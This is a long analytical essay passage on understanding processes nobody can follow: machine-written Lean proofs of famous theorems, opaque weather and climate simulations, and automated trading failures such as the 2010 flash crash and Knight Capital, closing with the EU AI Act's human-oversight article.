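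The history of Lean suggests that Superinteressante is only partly right to claim that people have to understand a proof to shorten it. A few years earlier, the mathematician Peter Scholze still had doubts about one of his own proofs, and a team led by Johan Commelin checked it in Lean. According to a presentation from Lean (2026), the team verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it. Lean checked each change immediately, so the team could try changes that they couldn't have judged on their own. The 76,000-line version is therefore weak evidence that anyone, human or machine, understands why the hypothesis is true.

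### The flood of proofs

When Alpöge's proof appeared, mathematicians already had far more AI-generated work than they could read. OpenAI had released hundreds of results at once in October. Superinteressante counts 377, Understanding AI 706, and Mehta, in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, 719 manuscripts. Seven hundred manuscripts as long as the quasi-Riemann paper would fill about 34,000 pages. A referee checking ten pages every working day would need nearly 14 years, and few referees could judge papers in more than a handful of fields.

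Translating papers into Lean can reduce this burden. Mehta reports that AI agents at the company Axiom Math turned the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,654 pages on algebraic geometry and related subjects, into about 16 million lines of checked code. At that rate, about 2,100 lines a page, Alpöge's 17 million lines would correspond to about 8,300 pages of ordinary mathematics. This is a thirtieth of his joke figure but more than the length of the Stacks Project.

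People must still check that each formal statement matches the theorem it is meant to express. For the Riemann hypothesis, experts had done this before the proof existed. New results seldom have a formal statement already in Mathlib, so 700 new theorems may require 700 such checks, and any new definitions they use must be checked too. Automatic proof checking moves much of the backlog from the proofs to the statements, which are far shorter, but the checker cannot confirm that they match the intended theorems.

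Whether people need to read a machine-written proof also depends on whether a readable one already exists. In August 2026 dozens of Claude agents wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Anthropic puts its length at 13 million lines, or about 10.5 million without automatically generated boilerplate. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who leads a human effort to formalise the same theorem, compiled and checked the code himself, but said that we learn nothing about mathematics from it, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. Mathematicians can leave those 13 million lines unread because they had accepted the theorem since the 1990s and could read the original papers to learn why it is true. When Alpöge released his proof, nobody had written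 a paper that explained it in this way.

### Whether a checked but unread proof is enough

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that mathematicians need more from a proof than correctness. For most of the history of mathematics, people who proved a new theorem had to grasp the ideas that made it true, and could then pass those ideas on for others to build on. Readers also did not have to take anyone's word for the theorem, because each of them could in principle check the proof alone. De Toffoli and Duede accept that formal proofs are the usual ideal of certainty, but think that the large number of AI-generated ones may lead mathematicians to choose a different ideal, in which people must be able to understand and share a proof.

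The argument about taking someone's word is weaker here than the argument about ideas. Anyone with a suitable computer can download Alpöge's files and run a checker, so nobody has to believe him, Anthropic or the Lean community. A sceptic with enough skill can write a new checker. But after the three-minute check, the sceptic knows only that every step passed. They could not explain one of the steps to a student or use its idea in another problem. In *On the current debate about AI replacing Mathematicians*, Goldreich similarly distinguishes a proof's power to convince people from the understanding it gives them. Bessis opens *The fall of the theorem economy* with a remark by the mathematician Bill Thurston that mathematics produces "clarity and understanding", and not theorems by themselves.

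Before the proof existed, an interviewer asked many mathematicians, over about a year and a half, how they would feel about a Lean-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that no human could understand. HeadTopics' *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ* summarises their answers. Jordan Ellenberg said 20 billion tokens (the units in which language models read and write) of Lean that nobody can read would not be a proof for him. Leo de Moura, who created Lean, thought such a proof would be a great achievement even if nobody understood it at first, because researchers could divide it up and study one part at a time. Adam Brown hoped AI would also become better than people at explaining proofs.

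Daniel Litt's answer is the most useful for judging Alpöge's proof. He distinguished a proof that people can't understand because it is badly explained from one that is too complex for anyone to read in a lifetime. He expected many mathematicians to work on the first kind, with help from AI. He thought the second kind would make them more confident of something they already believed, but wouldn't change their working lives much. On 20 November, nobody could tell which kind Alpöge had released. The shorter versions are strong evidence that it is the first.

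That makes "empty triumph" too harsh. Hundreds of papers contain results that assume the hypothesis, and the proof makes those results theorems even before anyone understands it. Mathematicians can also study the argument without fearing that a hidden mistake will ruin years of work. But De Toffoli and Duede are right that much of what mathematicians hoped to learn from a proof is still missing. IBTimes Australia reports that James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, was "super excited" to see the hypothesis proved but a little dissatisfied by AI's part in the proof.

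Duede defended the value of machine checking in an earlier paper with Kevin Davey, *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024). They begin with the four colour theorem, which Tymoczko had thought people could know only through experience. In their view, people can gain a priori knowledge from Appel and Haken's program because it repeats forms of reasoning that humans already use. A neural network's workings are opaque, so they argue that its output alone does not provide this knowledge. But if a checker that automates the way people check proofs accepts the network's proof, people can know the theorem a priori, even though they cannot follow the network and may be unable to survey the proof.

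Alpöge's case fits this argument closely. Claude's computation is sub-symbolic, and nobody can read in its weights and activations how it arrived at the theta lifts. But the proof it helped write is symbolic, and a checker needs only the proof. People who accept the theorem on these grounds have to trust the checkers, and the bug that Trail of Bits found shows that this trust can be misplaced. Human referees make mistakes too, though, and several independent checkers are probably more reliable than a few referees for a proof this long.

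Duede's two papers are compatible, because the first is about knowing that a theorem is true and the second is about what else a proof should give people. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a proof of the hypothesis, may have to decide how much that difference matters. According to unwire.hk, its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians. They don't specify whether mathematicians can generally accept a proof before they understand it. In early December IBTimes Australia reported that the institute had not decided whether to award the prize to Alpöge. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, said that the rules dated from "a pre-AI era".

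## Computer simulations whose equations are known but whose runs cannot be followed

A weather forecast, unlike a theorem, has a deadline. The forecasting program is based on equations that people wrote and understand, such as Newton's laws of motion applied to air, and programmers can read its code. Yet nobody can follow a run of the program from this morning's measurements to tomorrow's forecast.

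A weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and stores a few numbers for each, such as temperature, pressure, humidity and wind. The program works out how each box will change over the next few minutes, given the boxes around it, then repeats the calculation with the new numbers. Suppose the boxes are 100 km wide and each step covers ten minutes. A wind of 60 km an hour carries air a tenth of the way across a box in one step. If the box is at 10 °C and the air blowing in is at 12 °C, a simple version of the calculation gives a new temperature of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 12 = 10.2 °C, which anyone can check.

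The Earth's surface covers about 510 million square kilometres, so a global model of this kind needs about 51,000 columns of boxes. With 50 layers, that makes roughly 2.5 million boxes. If each needs 1,000 arithmetic operations per time step, the totals are as follows. (These are round numbers for illustration, not the specification of a particular model.)

| Simulated time | Operations | One reader at ten seconds an operation |
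|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes | 2.5 billion | 3,500 years |
| One day | 360 billion | 500,000 years |
| A century | 13 quadrillion | 18 billion years |

A reader would need about as long to work through a single time step as for the largest configurations in the four colour proof, and longer than the universe has existed for a century of simulated climate.

During the French Revolution, Gaspard de Prony divided the work of producing huge mathematical tables among many human computers. *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* points out that each of them needed to understand only their own step, while a master mathematician could in principle check every step. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) dates the change to the 1940s, when electronic computers began to carry out parts of the work between a theory and its applications in a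 way that people could not follow in detail.

### Opacity and the slow-down argument

Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person X at time t if X "does not know at t all of the epistemically relevant elements" of the process. In 2009 he added a stronger notion that his 2004 book, *Extending Ourselves*, had not named separately. A process is *essentially* epistemically opaque to X if and only if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all of those elements.

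A person can overcome the first kind of opacity by learning more, but not the second. Humphreys holds that most simulations are opaque to people in the second sense, because no person or group can examine every relevant element of them. Which elements are relevant depends on the process and the person. For example, one reader of a proof may need a step that another skips as trivial.

In his 2004 book, Humphreys argues that a computation would become transparent if it were slowed down until a person could examine each step. He concludes that practical constraints, above all the need for speed, are "the root cause of all epistemic opacity in this area". Since people cannot escape those constraints, he thinks they should stop insisting on transparency in computational science. Durán quotes the argument in full in *Against epistemic transparency in algorithmic science*.

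Creel replies in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* that the obstacle is a program's size, not its speed. Even the simplest calculation on a modern computer runs too fast for anyone to follow, but a programmer can understand it afterwards from the code and the log. A long program is too big for a reader to follow even then. The weather model supports this. At one operation every ten seconds, it would take 500,000 years to forecast tomorrow's weather, and the first time step alone would take longer than a human lifetime.

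On a more charitable reading of Humphreys, "the need for speed" means that scientists have to get through more operations than people could manage in the time available. He stresses that a prediction has to arrive before the event it predicts, so a model that runs too slowly is useless for forecasting. This is a reasonable explanation of why scientists use computers, but it does not show that people could survey a run in practice if there were no deadline. In 2009 Humphreys himself objected to philosophers who rely on what is possible only "in principle", and his imaginary reader with unlimited time is possible only in that sense.

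### What a reader would know at the end

Someone who lived long enough to check every operation in the one-day forecast, and found them all correct, might still be unable to say why the forecast includes a storm over Ireland.

A reader could point to the last operation that set the simulated wind speed over Ireland and to the numbers it used. But those numbers came from neighbouring grid boxes, which depended in turn on their own neighbours. If influence spreads by one box per time step, then after 144 steps the wind over Ireland may depend on conditions up to 144 boxes, or 14,400 km, away. A full explanation of the storm would list billions of operations, most of which made hardly any difference to it.

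Creel identifies a second source of opacity. Even if people could check the steps by hand, they would not understand how the steps combine to produce the result, or how much each one contributes. Humphreys quotes a remark by the physicist Steven Weinberg that raises the same problem for the slow-down argument. With a powerful enough computer, one could follow every molecule in a glass of water and end up with "a mountain of computer tape", but it is unclear how one would find turbulence or temperature in it. Someone has to describe the process in larger units first. A forecaster who says that warm, moist air met a cold front explains more about the storm than a complete list of the computer's operations does.

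Greif argues in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that the smallest steps explain so little because computers can model almost anything with the same few basic operations, so people cannot tell from those operations what is being modelled. An addition in a weather model is the same as an addition in a payroll program. The builder of a physical model, by contrast, chooses its parts to match parts of the thing modelled. In a hydraulic model of an economy, for instance, the flow of water through a pipe stands for a flow of money. With a computer model, people have to connect the model to the world at a higher level, by interpreting the output.

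Greif therefore distinguishes opacity about how a model works inside from opacity about how it relates to the world. A model can have one kind without the other. For example, nobody can follow a weather model's operations, but everyone knows which of its numbers are temperatures. Greif thinks scientists can accept some opacity inside a model as long as it does not hide the elements that represent the world. With neural networks, the relation to the world may be opaque as well.

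The dispute about the slow-down argument depends partly on how opacity is defined. Under Humphreys's definition, a process is not opaque to a reader who knows all its relevant elements, so the answer depends on whether the large-scale patterns count as elements. Claus Beisbart, whose account Greif summarises, defines a process as opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. By that standard, the reader who has spent 500,000 years on the forecast still faces an opaque process.

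### When there is no shortcut

Some processes may have no explanation in larger units. A cellular automaton, a row of cells that changes by a fixed rule, can show this with almost no mathematics. Each cell is 0 or 1, and each new row depends only on the row above. In the automaton known as Rule 30, a new cell is 1 if exactly one of these two statements is true:

- The cell above and to the left is 1.
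- At least one of the cell directly above and the cell above and to the right is 1.

Starting from a single 1, the first six rows are:

```
0 0 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 0
0 0 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 0 0
0 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0
0 0 1 1 0 1 1 1 1 0 0
0 1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 1 0
1 1 0 1 1 1 1 0 1 1 1
```

The middle column begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, and no one has found a pattern in it that provides a general shortcut. The only known way to find the middle cell of row 1,000 is, in effect, to work through the rows before it.

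Rule 90 looks just as simple. A new cell is 1 if exactly one of the cells above-left and above-right is 1. But this rule has a shortcut. If a row's number is a power of two, its only two 1s are that many cells to the left and right of the starting cell. Anyone who knows this can describe row 1,024 without working out the earlier rows.

Stephen Wolfram, who studied these automata in the 1980s, called a process computationally irreducible if there is no quicker way to find its outcome than to run it. No shortcut is known for Rule 30, though nobody has proved that none exists. Humphreys applied the slow-down argument to irreducible processes in particular. Using the words of the vision scientist David Marr, he described them as many processes acting at once "whose interaction is its own simplest description".

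Rule 30 is small enough to test the argument by hand. The first thousand rows after the start contain about a million cells, which a person could fill in over about 2,800 hours at ten seconds a cell. That person would have surveyed the whole process, but could only explain the value of the middle cell in the last row by showing all million cells. They could explain row 1,024 of Rule 90 in one sentence.

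If no shorter explanation exists, the person does not seem to be missing anything. A faster reader would not find one either, so the lack of an explanation is not a human weakness. This helps make sense of *Explaining Epistemic Opacity* (Alvarado 2021), which argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not come from the limits of the person trying to understand them, and would not change if those limits did. Most other accounts attribute opacity to the observer, who may lack technical skill, ignore good practice or have the limits all humans share.

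A person can know every cell of a Rule 30 run, so irreducibility is not quite what Humphreys meant by opacity. A fault that leaves no record, such as a stray particle flipping a digit in a computer's memory, may be a better example of opacity that doesn't depend on the observer, because a cleverer reader would learn no more about it from the log. Alvarado's claim is compatible with Humphreys's definition, since a process can be opaque to every possible X, but it challenges the explanation that the opacity comes from the nature of X.

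A process can also be irreducible only in its details. People can predict without a simulation that July will be warmer than January in Paris, but they need one to forecast next Tuesday's rain there.

### Less opacity at the price of a narrower question

In *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, San Pedro argues that opacity comes in degrees. The same process can be more opaque to one person than to another, or become less opaque to someone who studies it. Scientists can also reduce opacity by changing the process, which he illustrates with a pendulum.

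Let θ be the pendulum's angle from the vertical, L its length and g the acceleration due to gravity. The equation of motion is

d²θ/dt² + (g/L) sin θ = 0.

This has no solution in ordinary functions, so a computer usually approximates the motion in small time steps. For small swings, though, sin θ is nearly equal to θ. If the pendulum starts at rest at an angle θ₀, replacing sin θ with θ gives a simpler equation whose solution is

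θ(t) = θ₀ cos(√(g/L) t).

A simulation with a time step of a hundredth of a second needs 1,000 steps to find the pendulum's angle after ten seconds. The formula needs only one, and it also helps explain the pendulum's behavior. For example, a pendulum four times as long takes twice as long to swing because the length, L, appears under a square root. In San Pedro's view, expert knowledge has made an opaque process fully transparent, so simulations are not necessarily opaque.

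He considers the objection that the formula is no longer a computer simulation, and answers that this depends on how broadly one uses the term. He also admits that the expert knowledge may itself be opaque, in which case the opacity has only moved. The formula is transparent because it covers a narrower range of cases than the simulation did. It treats θ and sin θ as equal, but the difference between them grows from about half a per cent at 10 degrees to 21 per cent at 60 degrees.

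Humphreys could accept most of this. He agrees that an exact solution would remove the opacity, but notes that many problems have no known exact solution. San Pedro likewise does not claim that scientists can eliminate the opacity of complex systems. A weather model cannot be simplified, as a pendulum can by assuming small swings, and still forecast next Tuesday's rain.

### Errors that nobody can place

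A forecaster seldom wants to know every step of a run. They are more likely to want to know which part of the model to blame when a forecast is wrong, and Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency that can help:

- **Functional transparency** is knowing which algorithm, or general procedure, the program follows.
- **Structural transparency** is knowing how the code carries out that algorithm.
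- **Run transparency** is knowing what happened on a particular occasion, with particular hardware and data.

Someone can have any one of these without the others. Programmers who know exactly which equation they want to solve may call a ready-made function that treats their data in an unexpected way, and nothing looks wrong because the function still returns a number. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, ran the same model through two standard software packages and compared the results. Without following either run step by step, they found coding errors that other cosmologists had not known about.

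Run transparency matters even when the algorithm and the code are both sound. Cosmic rays can flip digits in the electronics of balloon-borne telescopes, and nobody could discover this by reading the program. Creel's distinction also shows what is missing from the slow-down argument. A person who follows one run learns about that run but may learn very little about what the program does with other data, especially if the run stopped at once with an error message.

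It is difficult even to find which part of a climate model is at fault. Scientists build these models from smaller models of the air, oceans, ice, clouds and vegetation, often adding new ones over many years. To make the parts work together, programmers use kludges, local fixes that work but have no basis in theory. Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg argued in 2010 that people understand such a model only if they can tell how much each part contributes to its successes and failures. They thought telling this was impossible for some complex climate models.

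A climate model can produce the right temperature because two errors cancel. As a simplified example, suppose the simulated clouds reflect too much sunlight and make the planet 1 °C too cold. Someone who does not know this adjusts the ocean model until the planet's temperature is right, which adds 1 °C. Years later, a colleague corrects the clouds, and the whole model becomes 1 °C too warm. The new cloud model seems to be at fault, although it is more accurate than the old one.

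Slowing the program down or shortening it would not reveal the mistake, because its parts compensate for one another. Part of the problem is that the adjustment, though a readable number in readable code, does not represent anything in the ocean. A computation can therefore be symbolic to the programmer and still contain steps that mean nothing to a climate scientist.

Creel accepts that kludges cause opacity but thinks Lenhard and Winsberg's test is too weak. For example, a well-known election model predicts that the governing party will win if the economy is strong. One can trace the model's success to a single component, the economy, without learning why voters behave this way. Creel also rejects the conclusion that scientists should give up on transparency when they can't fully achieve it, because partial transparency may be enough to find the error they are looking for.

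### Trusting a method without surveying it

People may not need to follow a simulation's run to be justified in trusting its result. In 2018 Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed computational reliabilism, the view that a person is justified in believing a result if it comes from a reliable simulation. Buijsman and Durán (2024) explain in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* that reliability means more than a good score. The evidence for it includes tests of the code, comparisons with observations, checks that small changes don't upset the results, the record of earlier uses, and expert knowledge.

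Durán defends this approach by arguing against the alternative. Suppose people trust an opaque program because a second program explains its results. They then need a reason to trust the second program, which may require a third. They can stop the regress by requiring either of the first two programs to be transparent. But Durán argues that a program does not justify its results by supplying the evidence for them itself. In his example, the evidence that an image shows a husky supports the answer "flute" just as well.

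This is a good argument against relying on a program's account of itself, but it doesn't apply to the cosmologists' method of comparing two packages. Buijsman and Durán acknowledge that reliabilism does not specify how to combine the different kinds of evidence, and so does not settle when a model is reliable or over what range of cases. A belief may be justified because the simulation is reliable, but a person deciding whether to act on a forecast has to find out whether it is reliable.

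People can manage without following a weather simulation's run because a service that issues daily forecasts can compare 365 of them a year with the actual weather. A projection of the climate in 2100 has no such record, and it describes conditions in which no one has tested the model.

Buijsman and Durán give the example of a neural network that researchers trained in 2018 to replace part of a climate model. It was very accurate on the test data but failed when the sea surface warmed by more than 4 °C, which was beyond anything in its training. The philosopher Suzanne Kawamleh argues that the network failed because it did not represent the physical processes. If she is right, known equations give people a reason to expect a model to work in new conditions, even when nobody can follow a run. They don't guarantee it, because physical models can fail in new conditions too, particularly where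 they rely on kludges.

John Symons and Ramón Alvarado argue that trust in a simulation should rest on observations, good engineering and established theory together. This makes justification harder to obtain than under reliabilism, but they leave unclear exactly how much support is enough.

In *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, Ratti (2026) asks how much control people have over a process instead of whether they can survey it. He adapts the idea of control from debates about autonomous weapons and sets two conditions for it, each of which can be met partly or fully. The "tracking" condition requires that a method respond to the standards that scientists in the field accept. The "tracing" condition requires that at least one scientist be able to explain, in the field's terms, how the method produced its result.

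His example is the polymerase chain reaction, a laboratory technique for copying DNA. Biologists satisfy the tracking condition by checking each stage against current benchmarks. They satisfy the tracing condition if one of them can explain how the stages led to the result. They don't have to follow individual molecules. By the same standard, a forecaster has some control over a weather model if they can check its forecasts against measurements and explain the storm over Ireland by the movement of air masses. They can do both without reading any of the 360 billion operations.

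Ratti uses these conditions to answer Humphreys's later worry that machine learning pushes people out of the centre of science. He argues that opacity reduces control only for certain purposes. In cancer research, a large machine-learning model may be useless for explaining how a tumour develops, because biologists can't match its parts to a mechanism. But they can still use it to sort tumours into types and compare those types with clinical and laboratory measurements. People also choose the data and decide which errors matter most, so they control much of the process even if they can't interpret the model.

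But the models can influence which purpose scientists choose. Ratti warns that biologists who adopt such models may come to put prediction and classification ahead of explaining mechanisms, which had been their field's aim, because the models suit the first two tasks but not the third.

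## Automated trading that finishes before anyone can decide

Many trading programs follow rules that their owners can state in a sentence. These programs don't have the unreadable weights of a neural network, and each decision may take far fewer steps than a weather forecast. But prices can collapse within seconds, so even a person who fully understands the rule may be too late to stop its effects. This happened in the United States in the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, and again on 1 August 2012, when the broker Knight Capital lost control of a program.

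### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated the crash together, and their staff described it in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

The market was already weak that day because of worries about Greek debt. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. E-Minis are futures contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time, and it finished in 20 minutes. In an earlier sale of this size, the company had combined manual trading with programs that did consider price and time, and it took more than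 five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts.

The rule's weakness is that heavy trading does not always mean many willing buyers. If 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the program aims to sell 900 in the next. If other traders buy those 900 and quickly resell them to one another, that minute's total might rise to 40,000, and the program would raise its target to 3,600 even though nobody new wants to own the contracts.

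High-frequency traders are firms whose programs trade very quickly and hold little for long. The joint report similarly describes how they bought many of the first contracts and soon began to resell them.

| Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The fund company's program starts selling |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders sell about 2,000 contracts to reduce their holdings, and the E-Mini falls about 3 per cent |
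| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings, and the price falls another 1.7 per cent |
| 2:45:28 | An automatic safeguard at the exchange stops trading in the E-Mini for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price steadies |
| About 2:51 | The program stops selling |
| About 3:00 | Most shares are back at normal prices |

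In the 15 seconds before the pause, someone reading at Brysbaert's average speed would get through about 60 words.

A separate crisis in individual shares began at about 2:45. Many firms' trading systems paused, as they were set to do after a sharp price move, so that staff could work out whether the prices were real, how much money the firm had at risk, and whether a disaster had happened that they had not heard about. Many firms stopped trading altogether. Others went back to trading by hand, but could not keep up with nearly ten times the usual volume and had to limit themselves to a few securities.

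With so few buyers left, some orders to sell at any price were filled by placeholder bids of one cent. Over 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 per cent above or below their 2:40 levels. The exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' regulatory body, cancelled them all after the market closed. Cancellation extended the decision window for those trades from seconds to hours, because people could undo the effects after finding out what had happened.

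The crash lasted less than half an hour, but explaining it took much longer. According to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, the regulators released preliminary findings on 18 May and the joint report on 30 September, 147 days after the crash.

### A full record and no agreed cause

The joint report's chain of events starts with the fund company's program. CME Group (2010) replied that the sale was genuine hedging and that its own markets had worked properly all day, though it had an obvious interest in saying so because it runs the exchange where E-Minis trade.

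The data company Nanex gave a different explanation, summarised in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (Golub, Keane and Poon, 2012). Nanex blamed a flood of price quotes and delays in the data feeds, and claimed that the program had only waited for buyers to accept its offers and had not pushed the price down. Menkveld and Yueshen later contradicted part of this when they studied the program's trades and found that half of its sell orders were market orders, which accept the best price available at once.

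Nanex also argued that most of the selling came after the price had reached its lowest point, and the joint report's figures support this. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45. It sold the other 40,000 or so in the next six minutes, more than twice as fast, while prices were rising. The sale cannot have caused the crash by itself, although it may have done so together with a shortage of buyers.

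In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used records of every regular E-Mini transaction from 3 to 6 May, with a code identifying each account, to measure second by second how traders' holdings changed as the price moved. For high-frequency traders, the relationship during the fall was essentially the same as on the previous three days, so their programs had apparently not malfunctioned or switched strategy. But they and the slower market makers, who also buy and resell within the day, never held more than 6,000 contracts between them, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. The joint report drew partly on an early version of this research, so the two accounts are not fully independent.

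Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara found signs that, in the hours before the crash, the traders who usually buy when others want to sell were at unusual risk of losing money. If this is right, the market had become fragile before the program started.

Investigators could therefore establish the order of events to the second, but they could not agree on the main cause. To settle the cause, they would need to know what would have happened without the sale, or with more buyers, which a list of trades does not show. *AI ethics and systemic risks in finance* describes a similar outcome after US government bond prices swung suddenly on 15 October 2014. The official investigators had data on individual participants but found no single clear cause.

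During the crash, traders lacked information as well as time. The exchange published prices and quantities but not the identities of buyers and sellers. Each firm knew its own rules and could only guess at everyone else's, so even a trader who could have slowed the market down would have seen only part of the process.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight's failure is a simpler case, because one firm owned all of the faulty program's code. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault to code that the firm had stopped using in 2003.

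Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares, the old code would send small orders and count the shares it had bought until the count reached 1,000. In 2005 programmers moved the counting function elsewhere and did not retest the old code. The old code could still send orders but would no longer stop once the customer's order was filled, which did no harm while nobody used it.

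In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange program due to start on 1 August. The new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once switched on the old code. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server read the flag in its old sense. It turned 212 customer orders into millions of small orders, which led to over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second. Checking each trade for ten seconds would take one person more than five years of full-time work. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost over $460 million on these positions.

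Staff had almost an hour and a half of warning. From 8:01 a.m. until the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent 97 e-mails that referred to the router and contained the error "Power Peg disabled", which named the old code. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The early part of this failure therefore came from inattention, since staff had time to act on a three-word message.

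After the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building in an account that was supposed to hold no more than $2 million. The monitoring screen did not show that limit or sound an alarm, and its figures fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also collected shares from several sources, so staff could not quickly trace them. Engineers searched for the fault while the router kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which made those servers run the old code as well.

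Knight's staff could easily have disconnected the router within the forty-five minutes, but they could not find the fault in that time. Knight had no written procedure for when to disconnect a system, so they tried to understand the problem before stopping the system. If the trades came at a steady rate, disconnecting the router after five minutes would have prevented nearly 90 per cent of them.

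### Price moves shorter than a human reaction

A person could have intervened at Knight, but some price moves are over before anyone can react. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues studied these moves in *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013). In the preprint, *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), they counted 18,520 of them in US shares between 2006 and 2011, about 12 per trading day.

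The definition comes from Nanex, whose founder was a co-author. A price must move at least ten times in the same direction without reversing and change by more than 0.8 per cent, all within 1.5 seconds. Johnson and colleagues argue that at very short timescales the market shifts abruptly from a mixture of people and machines to machines alone, and that extreme moves become frequent at those timescales. They put this transition at about 650 milliseconds for falls and 950 milliseconds for rises.

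By definition, these moves were so brief that people could hardly have interrupted them. Their speed does not show that programs reacting to one another caused them. Golub and colleagues examined 5,140 of the events, from four especially volatile months, and concluded instead that the rules governing trading were mainly to blame.

US rules protected only the best price displayed on each exchange. Suppose a trader wants to sell 600 shares at once. Exchange A has buyers for 100 shares at each of five prices: $50.00, $49.90, $49.70, $49.50 and $49.30. Exchange B has a buyer for 100 shares at $50.00 and another for 1,000 at $49.99. If the trader uses an "intermarket sweep order", they must send 100 shares to B to match its best price, but may send the other 500 to A. The price on A then drops instantly by 1.4 per cent, even if no other program reacts and although B still has a buyer at $49.99.

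Golub and colleagues found that sweep orders started 68 per cent of the events, and that exchanges' automatic forwarding of orders started another 5 per cent. They could not classify the rest. In one of the events, on 7 October 2008, Goldman Sachs shares fell 1.6 per cent in under 400 milliseconds over 58 trades, the last 57 of which were marked as sweep orders.

The mark shows how an order reached the exchange, but not why someone sent it, so some of these orders may still have been reactions to other programs. However, later research also suggests that chain reactions are not the usual cause. *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes* (Braun, Fiegen and colleagues, 2018) found that a single market order caused the largest part of the price change in at least 60 per cent of the events studied. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) compared several years of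 US data and concluded that the dominant factor is liquidity, meaning how easily traders can buy or sell without moving the price.

The disagreement affects what regulators should change, but a person would have had almost no time to step in either way. The events in Golub and colleagues' sample lasted 413 milliseconds on average, about as long as it takes to read one or two words.

### Stopping trades that nobody has understood

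Exchanges and brokers therefore use safeguards that work without anyone knowing what has gone wrong. A circuit breaker stops trading for everyone after a large price move. One caused the five-second pause on 6 May 2010, and Kirilenko and colleagues explain how it worked.

Many investors leave stop orders, standing instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level. Each sale can push the price down to the next investor's level and set off another. The exchange's software checked whether a chain of stop orders would move the E-Mini by more than 6 points, then a little over half a per cent. If so, it suspended trading for five seconds. Traders could still place, change or cancel orders during the pause, and an auction then set a new starting price. Duffy (2010) of CME Group told the US Senate that trading resumed at 1,056.75 and the price reached 1,097 within three minutes.

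The five-second pause gave buyers time to place orders before any more sales could go through, though nobody diagnosed the crash in that time. The timing suggests the pause helped, especially since the fund company's program kept selling afterwards, but we can't tell from one episode what the price would have done without it.

The pauses at individual firms had the opposite effect on shares. A firm that stops trading protects itself but withdraws its buy orders, so the remaining firms trade with fewer buyers. A circuit breaker avoids this by stopping buyers and sellers together. After the preliminary report, the SEC announced circuit breakers for every share in the S&P 500.

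Price limits, by contrast, let trading continue but block orders outside a set range. They would prevent the one-cent trades of 6 May, but do much less to stop a program that places too many orders at ordinary prices. Knight's router had a limit of 9.5 per cent above or below the market price. The limit did not apply to the 212 orders, which had arrived before the market opened, and it would have let through any number of trades within that range.

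A kill switch cuts off one program or firm, either when a person presses it or when the program exceeds a preset limit. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* says the controls regulators expect of brokers include ones that halt a malfunctioning system. At Knight, a program could have compared the number of shares customers had ordered with the number the router was buying, without anyone having to look at individual trades or know about the old code.

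Knight's $2 million account limit could also have stopped the trading automatically if the firm had connected it to the router. The unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so the cut-off would have acted within about a second. A limit this low might also stop legitimate trading on a busy day, so someone has to decide in advance how many false alarms to accept.

These safeguards still depend on human understanding. People can do the thinking before trading starts, but they can also do it badly. A rule in force since 2011 already required brokers to have automatic controls on erroneous orders. Knight's staff reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they complied with it, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first that the SEC (2013) brought under this rule.

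### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for faults, interpret its output and overrule it. Those people must also be able to halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar.

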